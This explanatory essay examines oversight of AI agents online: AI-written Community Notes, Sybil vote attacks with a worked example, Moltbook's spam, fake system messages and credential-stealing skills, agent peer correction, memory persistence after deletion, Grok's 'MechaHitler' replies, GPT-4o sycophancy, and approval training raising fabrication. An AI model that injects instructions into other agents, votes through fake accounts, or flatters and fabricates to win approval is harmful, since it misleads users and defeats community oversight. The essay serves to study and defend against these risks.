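In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, argue that readers trust a note because of who approved it, regardless of who drafted it. Writing notes is slow work that models do well. Rating them is quick, and it is how the community exercises its authority.

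X adopted this design in September 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, anyone may enter an AI writer if it has its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. The writer must first pass a test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must predict that enough would do well. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish notes.

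After that, the number of notes an AI writer may publish depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that have drawn enough ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may publish 500. If eight of a writer's last ten decided notes were unhelpful, it may publish only two a day. These limits are much stricter than any that people face. Human writers' notes are rated helpful 10.4% of the time and unhelpful 9.0%, so an AI writer with the same record could publish about five notes a day.

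The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It saves ratings by dropping weak drafts and deleting notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86%.

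The only detailed field test by outsiders had more mixed results. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human notes). Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. The formula's penalties hold down the score of a note with few ratings. SpaceXAI's writer now gets many posts earlier, because writers with a good record can see posts that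 fewer people have flagged.

These results support the idea that AI can write notes that people of different views accept, but they are weaker evidence that the notes are true. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong. SpaceXAI trains one of its writing models on what contributors found helpful, and its June results count approvals without measuring accuracy. Raters can catch an error only if they check the sources, and they have less reason to do so when a note is well written.

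Li and colleagues also worried that people would stop writing notes. Miller and colleagues say the AI notes add to human work, since 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human note. But their own figures suggest that AI notes replaced some human ones. If the number of helpful notes rose from 100 to 186, and the Community Writer's share was still 52% in September, as it had been in June, then everyone else wrote about 89. Human-written helpful notes would then have fallen by at least 11%. AI may not be the cause, as contributors were already leaving.

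Community Notes is also less of a community system than its name suggests, because X now sets the rules of the vote and writes about half of the notes that win it. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. These writers do follow the same quotas as AI writers run by others, SpaceXAI has published the code, and contributors still decide which notes appear.

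### When the voters are false

The design relies on people to rate notes, but an agent that controls an ordinary account can rate them too. In a Sybil attack on a plain vote, one operator's accounts outnumber everyone else's. Bridging makes the attack harder because the accounts have to appear to disagree with each other.

Suppose 100 honest people have rated note B, 90 of them at +1 and 10 at −1. An operator who wants X to show the note could add thousands of accounts at +1, all voting Helpful. The average rating on that side would rise from 0.84 to nearly 1, but i_n would reach only 0.20. To get i_n past 0.40, the operator needs accounts that the software places at −1, which means accounts that have rated notes the way people on that side do.

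However, the operator would need only 13 of them. Adding 13 false Helpful votes to the 10 honest ones raises the average at −1 to 0.57, which lifts i_n just over 0.40. Under the old 84% rule, the same operator would have needed about 53 accounts, but could have used any accounts. Bridging makes most false votes ineffective, but gives great weight to a false vote on the side where few honest people have voted.

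Hiding a good note is even easier. Publishing needs support from both sides, so an attacker only has to reduce support on one. If the same 100 people had rated note A, one extra Not Helpful vote at −1 would lower its i_n from 0.41 to 0.38, and X would not show it. Note A only just passed, and a note with a wider margin would survive more such votes. But Truong and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations of the full algorithm, where 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

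Small groups seem to have already used coordinated votes to remove corrective notes on X. Indicator found that five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK general election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they were protecting, and an unusually high share of the notes on 84 tweets stopped being shown. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. In a case described by Columbia Journalism Review, the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note showing on X as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. Neither case proves that the votes changed the outcome, because notes also lose their status for honest reasons.

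Neither case required AI, but agents make it easier to keep up a convincing false account. A person who runs false accounts on both sides has to remember what each is supposed to believe and rate hundreds of unrelated notes accordingly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt as they imitate human social behaviour. Such a swarm could do this work for very little money. Its accounts also need not resemble one another, which makes them harder to find by the usual method of looking for copies. Schroeder and colleagues present swarms as an emerging threat whose eventual impact is still uncertain.

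### Testing the defences

The simplest defence is to let only older accounts vote. This helps against someone who decides to interfere in an election six weeks before polling day. It does little against an attacker who starts early, because an agent can wait while fifty accounts age at once. In the British case, only two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election, so the other three had some other history on the site.

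Communities can also make voters earn their influence, as X does by excluding raters whose judgement has been poor. A false account then has to do useful work before it can do harm. Under the 2022 rule, a rater could disagree with the verdict on a third of the notes that counted and still keep their vote. That margin protects honest people who make mistakes or hold unusual opinions, but a careful attacker can also use it. A stricter rule would shrink the margin, but the 2022 rule already excluded about half of all raters. A good record is also easier to earn when a model can predict which notes people will find helpful, as SpaceXAI's models now do.

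A gentler version keeps unreliable raters in the count but gives them less weight. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests this on real ratings from X, after replacing the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 172,780 active raters with ratings from artificial raters. A third of the artificial raters voted by party, a third voted at random and a third called everything helpful. The method gave an honest rater more weight than an artificial one at least 95% of the time, but an artificial rater's vote still counted for around half of a normal one. The artificial raters were also crude and didn't coordinate, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would handle agents that rate sensibly for months and misbehave on the few notes that matter to their operator.

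Limits per operator deal with the Sybil attack more directly. If all the accounts run by one person or company share a single vote, the attacker in the example needs 13 willing people instead of 13 accounts. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agents, applies a version of this idea by discounting endorsements between agents that appear to have the same owner, based on signs such as shared registration details. An operator who hides the connection escapes the discount, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how reliably ownership can be checked. Li and colleagues therefore want privacy-preserving proof that each rating account belongs to a distinct person, which a personhood credential would provide.

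X already checks the phone number and email address behind each AI writer, but it doesn't limit each operator to one account. SpaceXAI runs several itself. Having several accounts matters less for writing notes, since every note still has to win a vote, but letting one operator rate notes through several accounts would defeat the purpose of the vote.

Even a perfect limit would leave two problems, the first being that real people can coordinate. The Telegram subscribers may all have been separate people with a right to vote, in which case no identity check would have excluded them. X could look for sudden waves of votes from people who had never shown an interest in the subject, but it would have to distinguish an organised campaign from a note that has just gone viral.

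People may also let their agents vote for them. Suppose 100 verified people, from both sides, each ask an assistant to rate notes on their behalf, and most of the assistants run on the same model. Nobody has cheated, but the votes will tend to be wrong about the same notes. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 votes is about as reliable as the average of five independent ones. Bridging could make this worse, because it would count agreement between the two sides' assistants as agreement between the two sides.

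Smaller communities would struggle to copy the method. A note on X generally needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than that. Many answers on a programming forum would never get ten votes. Programmers also don't divide into two lasting camps over whether a command deletes backups, so there may be no disagreement to bridge. Most people who vote for the bad answer haven't tried the command, and a reply from someone who has would be more useful than their votes.

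## Do AI agents keep order among themselves?

If AI agents could police one another, hosts and volunteers would have much less to do. On the programming forum, a third agent might recognise that the command deletes the backups and post a warning within minutes, at any hour. Such a warning would be an example of peer correction, in which agents warn, contradict or discourage other agents in replies. Moltbook, a social network for agents where TomWikiAssist posted about its block from Wikipedia, is the obvious place to look for peer correction.

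### How Moltbook works

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built most of Moltbook with his own AI assistant and opened it on 28 January 2026. The site resembles Reddit: agents post in topic groups called submolts, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its operator runs OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist, and installs a set of instructions from Moltbook. The agent registers, and the operator confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that goes off every 30 minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Unlike Reddit, Moltbook's host can therefore change what thousands of agents do within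 half an hour by editing the checklist.

Moltbook had little moderation at first. It didn't limit how fast an account could post or check that the poster was an agent. Within a week it had the usual problems of a social network, including spam and manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. In early February the site added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, but people could still get past it by giving the puzzle to a model.

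The security company Wiz also found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. It contained 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million keys, each of which let its holder post as a particular agent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every key before it reopened on 3 February. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

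Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed price. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a Meta executive who valued it as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented on Moltbook by 6 October. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. The remaining agents write roughly 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new ones join.

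### Do agents correct one another?

*Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looks for peer correction in an archive of 39,026 Moltbook posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. It examines whether agents object more often when a post urges others to act.

To measure this, they gave each post a "directive intensity" score by counting how many of 38 text patterns it matched, up to 10. Of the patterns, 23 covered instructions in general and 15 covered sensitive steps, such as running something on a computer. About 18% of posts matched at least one. They used a separate set of rules to classify each comment as an affirmation, a correction, an adverse reaction or neutral. Corrections were replies that discouraged or cautioned against what the post proposed.

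Replies were more likely to be corrective when posts were more directive. For each one-standard-deviation increase in a post's directiveness score, the odds that a reply was corrective rose by a factor of 1.136 (95% interval 1.043 to 1.237). The estimate accounts for similarity among comments under the same post. The link is probably real but weak. If 10% of replies to an average post were corrective, the share would be 11.2% for a post scoring one standard deviation higher and 14% for a post scoring three higher.

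Manik and Wang then tested whether corrections affected the discussion by comparing comments in the 12 hours before a thread's first correction with those in the 12 hours after it. Across all usable threads, the typical change was close to zero, because most comments had no directive language to begin with. They therefore focused on threads with directive language before the correction, which left only 32. In these, the average directive-language score fell by 0.18, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.01. The median fell by 0.225, and its interval excluded zero.

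Even that fall may come from how they chose the threads. They included only threads with directive language before the correction but didn't require any after it, and a group chosen for high early scores will tend to score lower later even if nobody intervenes.

Agents that received corrections were slightly less directive in their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions than in the rest of their output, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

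Agents on Moltbook do object to one another, and somewhat more often when a post urges action. This peer correction falls well short of effective oversight. The score measures the form of a post, not whether it is dangerous, so "back up your database before you upgrade" might score as high as "run this script for free tokens". Some corrections may also have been wrong, and even a sound correction leaves the bad post up and its author free to post again.

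An agent that posts a mistake probably won't read a correction. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads. Agents also rarely used downvotes, which human forums rely on to push bad answers down the page. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote, whereas on Reddit 10–20% of votes are typically downvotes.

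### The harm that remained

Many harmful posts stayed up alongside these corrections. In *When Agents Talk*, the research firm 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. The model classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

The total depends heavily on the manipulative posts, which made up 12.88% of the sample. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad, and its human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on these posts. Toxic posts made up 3.7%. The 1.48% classed as malicious is the most reliable figure, because a security specialist reviewed those posts. One of them invited agents to join a project by running a single command, which would have run a stranger's script on the operator's computer. Another offered free access to an AI model through a server that could have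 read everything the agent sent.

At that rate, an agent that read 50 random posts would be slightly more likely than not to encounter a malicious one. It couldn't avoid them by choosing its submolts carefully, because harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and software tools.

On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. Some contained a fake system message meant to make other agents upvote and follow the accounts. Agents that wrote careful replies could not have kept up, but the host could have stopped the posts by limiting posting speed. If the classifier counted all 7,179 as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts. Without them, 15.6% of the remaining posts would still have been harmful.

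10a Labs counted posts and did not examine whether replies stopped other agents from acting on them, so peer correction may have prevented some harm that its figures don't show. In one warning, an agent reported that another agent had scanned 286 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw and found one, disguised as a weather tool, that stole passwords and keys. The post received 4,936 upvotes, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Operators who saw the post could avoid the skill, but the agents on Moltbook could not remove it from the marketplace that offered it.

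### What happened when the host stepped in

Moltbook's host deleted posts in February, although Manik and Wang describe the site as free from centralised moderation by design. Chen and colleagues downloaded the site's posts on 9 February and again a week later, by which time the host had deleted 57,093 of the posts in the first download. About 87% of the deleted posts matched keywords for spam, mostly schemes to create cryptocurrency tokens.

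The clean-up worked on the spam itself. Among posts from 7 to 9 February, the visible share of spam fell from 62.6% to 1.0%. But discussion did not recover. Posts had received an average of 31.7 comments up to 6 February. The average was 8.3 for posts from the next three days and 1.7 for those from the week after, when more than half of all posts received none. (Manik and Wang's archive had only one comment for every seven posts, so it probably missed most of the early replies.)

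Chen and colleagues think comments fell because the novelty wore off and agents went back to their main jobs. Spam had also inflated the early figure, because Chen and colleagues removed spam posts from their averages but not spam comments. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected from the site's first days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Even if a third of the early comments were spam, a fall from about 21 genuine comments per post to 1.7 would still be steep.

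Agents correct one another through replies, so other agents can't correct a post they don't reply to. The host could remove spam, but that did not give the remaining agents a reason to read and reply to one another's posts.

Moltbook could, however, change how agents behaved by changing their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes from archived copies of its instruction files and examined what agents did after each one. Limits on posting rates and filters on content had an immediate effect. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had almost no effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist.

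The lack of downvotes may therefore reflect the checklist more than the agents' abilities. If Moltbook added a step requiring agents to check risky advice and downvote it, they would probably do so, though they might judge the advice badly. The host would then be organising the peer correction, and an operator who wanted to cause trouble could delete the step from their own agent's instructions.

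### How much of this was people?

People may have been directing many of the agents, which would weaken all of this evidence. Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post at irregular times.

Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one account's gaps are 4, 4, 3.5 and 4.5 hours, and another's are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient is about 0.1 for the first and over 1.4 for the second. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

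Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including a mock religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The shutdown allowed a partial check of whether irregular timing indicates human involvement. Moltbook reset the keys, so operators had to set up their agents' access again, and Li expected the agents that people were actively using to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the theory, but Li had no accounts whose true status was known.

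The method probably also counts some unattended agents as human-influenced. Li assumes that agents wake every four hours or more, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a 30-minute cycle. If an agent checks Moltbook every 30 minutes and posts at random on one visit in eight, the gaps between its posts will average four hours, with a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 1/8), or about 0.94. Li's method would class this agent as unclear, and a burst of posts on one busy day could push the coefficient above 1 without any human involvement. The method can also count human-influenced agents as unattended, because a person can schedule prompts at regular times.

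The 54.8% figure is uncertain, but human influence was clearly widespread. That weakens Manik and Wang's claim to have observed a "purely synthetic" society, since people may have prompted some of the corrections. It also makes the spam and scams poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Moltbook is still a fair test of what an overseer would face, because any public forum that admits agents will get a mixture of unattended agents and agents that people are steering. 10a Labs similarly argues that a malicious instruction can do the same damage whether a person or an agent posted it.

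### What helps a team of agents

Controlled experiments can remove the human influence. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal. In one task they had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

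In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program. With the other two, the differences were 1 and 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coding agents kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it.

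The researchers then tried different ways to close the gap. The table shows the results for all five models on the sepsis task. The last column shows the share of each gain that can be explained by differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught over the basic team | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
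| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either.

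It worked better to make one coding agent the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any file. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, also seems to have helped, but by making the agents more cautious in their own parts. Each measure had uneven results alone, and only the two together worked reliably. The combination was also the most reliable in a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though with one model it closed only part of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in that task.

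The failures probably carry over to open networks better than the remedies do. The teams had a shared goal and no hostile members, yet mutual criticism did not make them safe. Agents on a public forum belong to different operators, some of whom want to cause harm, so there is less reason to expect them to look after the whole site. The comparison isn't exact, because the coding agents could use their assigned parts as an excuse, and forum agents usually have no assigned part. But an agent told by its operator to answer database questions may well treat a dangerous reply in the next thread as outside its job.

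A safety lead would be harder to reproduce. In the experiment, the researchers arranged for the manager to appoint one, and the other agents had no reason to resist it. On the programming forum, the host or the moderators would have to choose an agent, let it hide other people's posts, and deal with its mistakes and with operators who tried to trick it. A safety specification is easier to publish, but the agents in the experiment received theirs as part of their work, whereas an operator on a public forum can leave it out of an agent's instructions.

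## What can an overseer correct when agents learn from what they read?

When moderators delete a harmful post, they stop other agents from reading it, but agents that have already read it may keep acting on it. How to correct those agents depends on how the post changed them.

What an agent reads can change its behaviour most quickly through its context, the text the model is given while it works, such as its instructions and the thread it is answering. A post in the context can affect the agent's next reply. Its influence normally ends when the agent moves on to another task, unless the agent has saved something to persistent memory. A saved note can return to the context weeks later, on a different site.

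Training takes longer. A developer may train a later model on a site's posts, or on people's reactions to what an agent wrote, and this changes every agent that runs on the new version. Operators can get a similar result by selection. Someone who runs ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most upvotes will end up with one that suits the site's audience, even if no version learned anything.

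| Route | How soon it works | Who can see it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | In the next reply | Anyone can read the thread; only the operator can read the instructions | Moderators, before the agent reads the post; afterwards the operator can stop the task |
| Memory | From the next session, for as long as the note lasts | The operator, if they look | The operator |
| Training | Usually weeks or months | The developer | The developer, except in copies that operators have downloaded |
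| Selection | Days to months | The operator | The operator; the host can change which posts win attention |

Agents on Moltbook act on what they read there, according to Zenity Labs' security research in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*.

### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose a post on a forum for agents recommends a command that deletes backups. Every half hour, 40 more agents read it. If moderators remove the post after six hours, 480 agents will have read it. If one in ten saved the advice, 48 copies remain in memories that the moderators can't reach.

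The table varies the removal time and the share of readers that save the advice.

| Moderators remove the post after | Agents that have read it | Copies if 1% save it | Copies if 10% save it | Copies if 50% save it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 0.4 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 0.8 | 8 | 40 |
| 6 hours | 480 | 4.8 | 48 | 240 |
| 24 hours | 1,920 | 19.2 | 192 | 960 |

Removing the post six times faster has the same effect as making agents six times less likely to save it. Moderators control the removal time, while operators and developers control the saving rate, for instance by requiring agents to check a stranger's advice before saving it. Once the post is removed, both numbers are fixed, and somebody has to delete the notes agents have already saved.

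Fast removal helps less if most readers come early. If 240 agents read the post in the first half hour, and that number halves every half hour, the six-hour total is still about 480. But if the post were removed after an hour, 360 agents would already have read it instead of 80, so the saving rate would matter more.

Removal time matters most when agents repeat the advice. In the earlier example, a post gets 40 new readers every half hour, and one in ten saves it. If the post stays up for half an hour, four agents save it, and the advice keeps spreading only if more than a quarter of them post it again. If it stays up for six hours, 48 agents save it, and the advice keeps spreading if slightly more than one in 48 posts it again.

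Operators may not find the notes even when they look for them. MJ Rathbun's operator could not say when some lines in the agent's personality file had appeared. An agent may also have copied the advice into a summary or a search index. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics, reports that the usual methods of forgetting change one copy and leave the others in place. Only 66 of the works dealt with forgetting, and only 27 offered a way to roll back a mistake. Some of those 27 could restore a stored fact but not reverse an action outside the agent, such as deleting backups.

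Many agents keep records of past tasks and draw general rules from them. If an operator deletes a bad rule but keeps the records of tasks done under it, the agent may infer the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". Their evidence is indirect because they found associations between earlier and later rules but did not prove that one caused the other.

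They also tested a remedy in which the agent keeps its records but works out new advice for each task and discards it afterwards. In four comparisons, discarding the advice raised success on new tasks by 3 to 28 percentage points. Those agents were learning from their own work, not from strangers' posts, and the remedy leaves the old records in place. But it would give an operator fewer things to search for after a bad post.

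### From Tay to Grok

The best-known case of a chatbot learning from a hostile public is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) explains that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), users baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down and apologised. Tay is a poor guide to current agents because developers don't normally retrain a language model while it is talking to people.

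Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, behaved similarly on 8 July 2025, but for a different reason. It posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes an explanation from its developer, xAI. An update late the previous evening had restored some old instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and another to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said its experiments showed that these instructions made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

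This explanation fits learning through context, but it probably isn't complete. A third instruction to Grok, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, could have caused trouble in any thread. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Outsiders also have only xAI's own account of what its experiments found.

Moderators could have removed the replies one by one, but Grok would have kept producing more until xAI changed the instructions. xAI could act within a day because it developed and operated Grok and also owned X. On an ordinary forum, the moderators would have to find the agent's operator and then persuade them to act.

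Removing the posts did not end their influence either. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account said it was working to remove them, according to PolitiFact (2025). A week later, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from xAI that when users asked a newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The original posts had left copies across the internet, and a search brought one into the model's context, so xAI had to change the model's instructions again.

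### When the audience does the training

Votes and likes seem like a natural way to teach an agent what a community wants. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models on an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers, played by another model, each chose one post from every pair. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning posts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

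Another model checked the posts for disinformation, such as a bombing's death toll given as 80 when the article put it at 78 or more. In the most striking case, Qwen was trained on both winners and comments. Readers preferred its posts to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though it was instructed to stay truthful.

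The other results were more mixed. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience. They gave these simulated readers demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The table shows each model's gain in engagement over an even split and the relative change in its rate of disinformation.

| Model and readers | Gain, winners only | Disinformation, winners only | Gain, winners and comments | Disinformation, winners and comments |
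|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 5.4 points | +139% | 7.5 points | +189% |
| Qwen, demographics | 2.4 points | −12% | 5.7 points | +77% |
| Llama, biographies | 2.8 points | −15% | 2.4 points | −29% |
| Llama, demographics | 5.1 points | −25% | 5.8 points | −3% |

Engagement rose in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three, all with Qwen. Training for approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but it doesn't always. The simulated readers could not check claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications.

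The closest follow-up to El and Zou's study used a different task and, in its main experiments, models no larger than theirs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and a 4B version to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the models shifted a simulated juror's belief. When the juror was hard to convince, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from lies. Neither study trained a model as large as those behind the most capable agents of late 2026, so the size of the effect in such agents is unknown.

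However, a large commercial model has gone wrong under similar pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this probably helped weaken the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI could not have replaced the model this way if operators had been running downloaded copies on their own machines.

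Selection can produce the same drift without any training. Suppose 10% of an operator's agents exaggerate, and each of them wins 10% more attention than each of the others. Every day, the operator divides its accounts between the two styles in proportion to the attention each style won the day before. After 24 days, just over half of the agents exaggerate. No individual agent has changed or saved a bad note, so there is no memory to clean. The host can help because its ranking system determines which posts win attention. If it removed the 10% advantage, the exaggerators' share would stop growing, but the operator would still have to replace the ones already running.

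### Habits that belong to the group

Checking agents one at a time can miss a habit that develops between them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two agents picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and didn't know it was part of a group. With three of the four models tested, groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while groups using the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer.

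Ashery and colleagues then offered just two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, agents showed no significant preference, yet the groups settled on one letter more often than the other. The bias came from how the agents responded to their early games. In one test with Llama 3.1, agents that had played M and then Q, failing to match each time, chose M next in 85% of cases. Agents that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q next in only 45%. An overseer who tested new agents individually would have missed this bias.

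Clearing one agent's memory would not remove such a habit. In the same test, an agent that failed to match in its first game switched letters 97% of the time, so an agent with an empty memory would soon pick up the group's choice again. Operators would have to clear many memories at once, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to strangers.

The experiment also shows that a few agents can change a group's habit. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter. The share of the group needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

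The agents in this study were agreeing on a letter, which is harmless, and they earned points for agreeing, which agents on a forum usually don't. The study shows that a shared habit can arise without any individual source, but it doesn't show that harmful habits will arise on a real site. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they differed so much that the percentages can't be used to predict how current agents will behave.

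### Can a community teach agents its rules?

Moderators can remove a post, but operators and developers have to correct the agents that have already read it. If agents can pick up bad habits from a site, they might also pick up good ones.

There is some evidence that agents adapt to an online space while they are in it. In the simulated social network of *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), signs of what other users usually do mainly affected what kind of response agents gave, while signs of what was popular also made them more likely to respond at all. This could help a community whose members check their sources, but it would also help a popular falsehood spread.

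Agents on Moltbook have tried to enforce standards too. Chen and colleagues report that some used the term "LinkedIn Molty" to mock generic, inauthentic posts. A widely shared post criticised the site for rewarding "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". These examples show that agents can state a norm, but not that the agents being criticised changed their behaviour. Manik and Wang looked for lasting effects of peer correction on Moltbook and found none that they could distinguish from chance.

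A community may not need agents to remember its rules. If agents reread a rules page on every visit, moderators can correct a bad rule by editing the page, and every agent that follows the page will get the new version. An agent that memorises a rule may keep it after the community has dropped it, or apply it on a site where it makes no sense. The rules page still depends on operators telling their agents to obey it.

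Agents also need to distinguish the community's rules from a stranger's instructions. Otherwise, whoever posted the dangerous command could add that the moderators require every agent to run it. A page that only moderators can edit would be much safer than advice in replies, as long as agents treat the replies as claims to check rather than orders.

Votes need more care, because one person can cast many of them, and even honest voters may reward what pleases them. On the programming forum, a report from someone who tested the command on a spare server should count for more than fifty upvotes from people who only read the answer. Timing also matters, because a reader may thank an agent today and discover next week that the backups are missing. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

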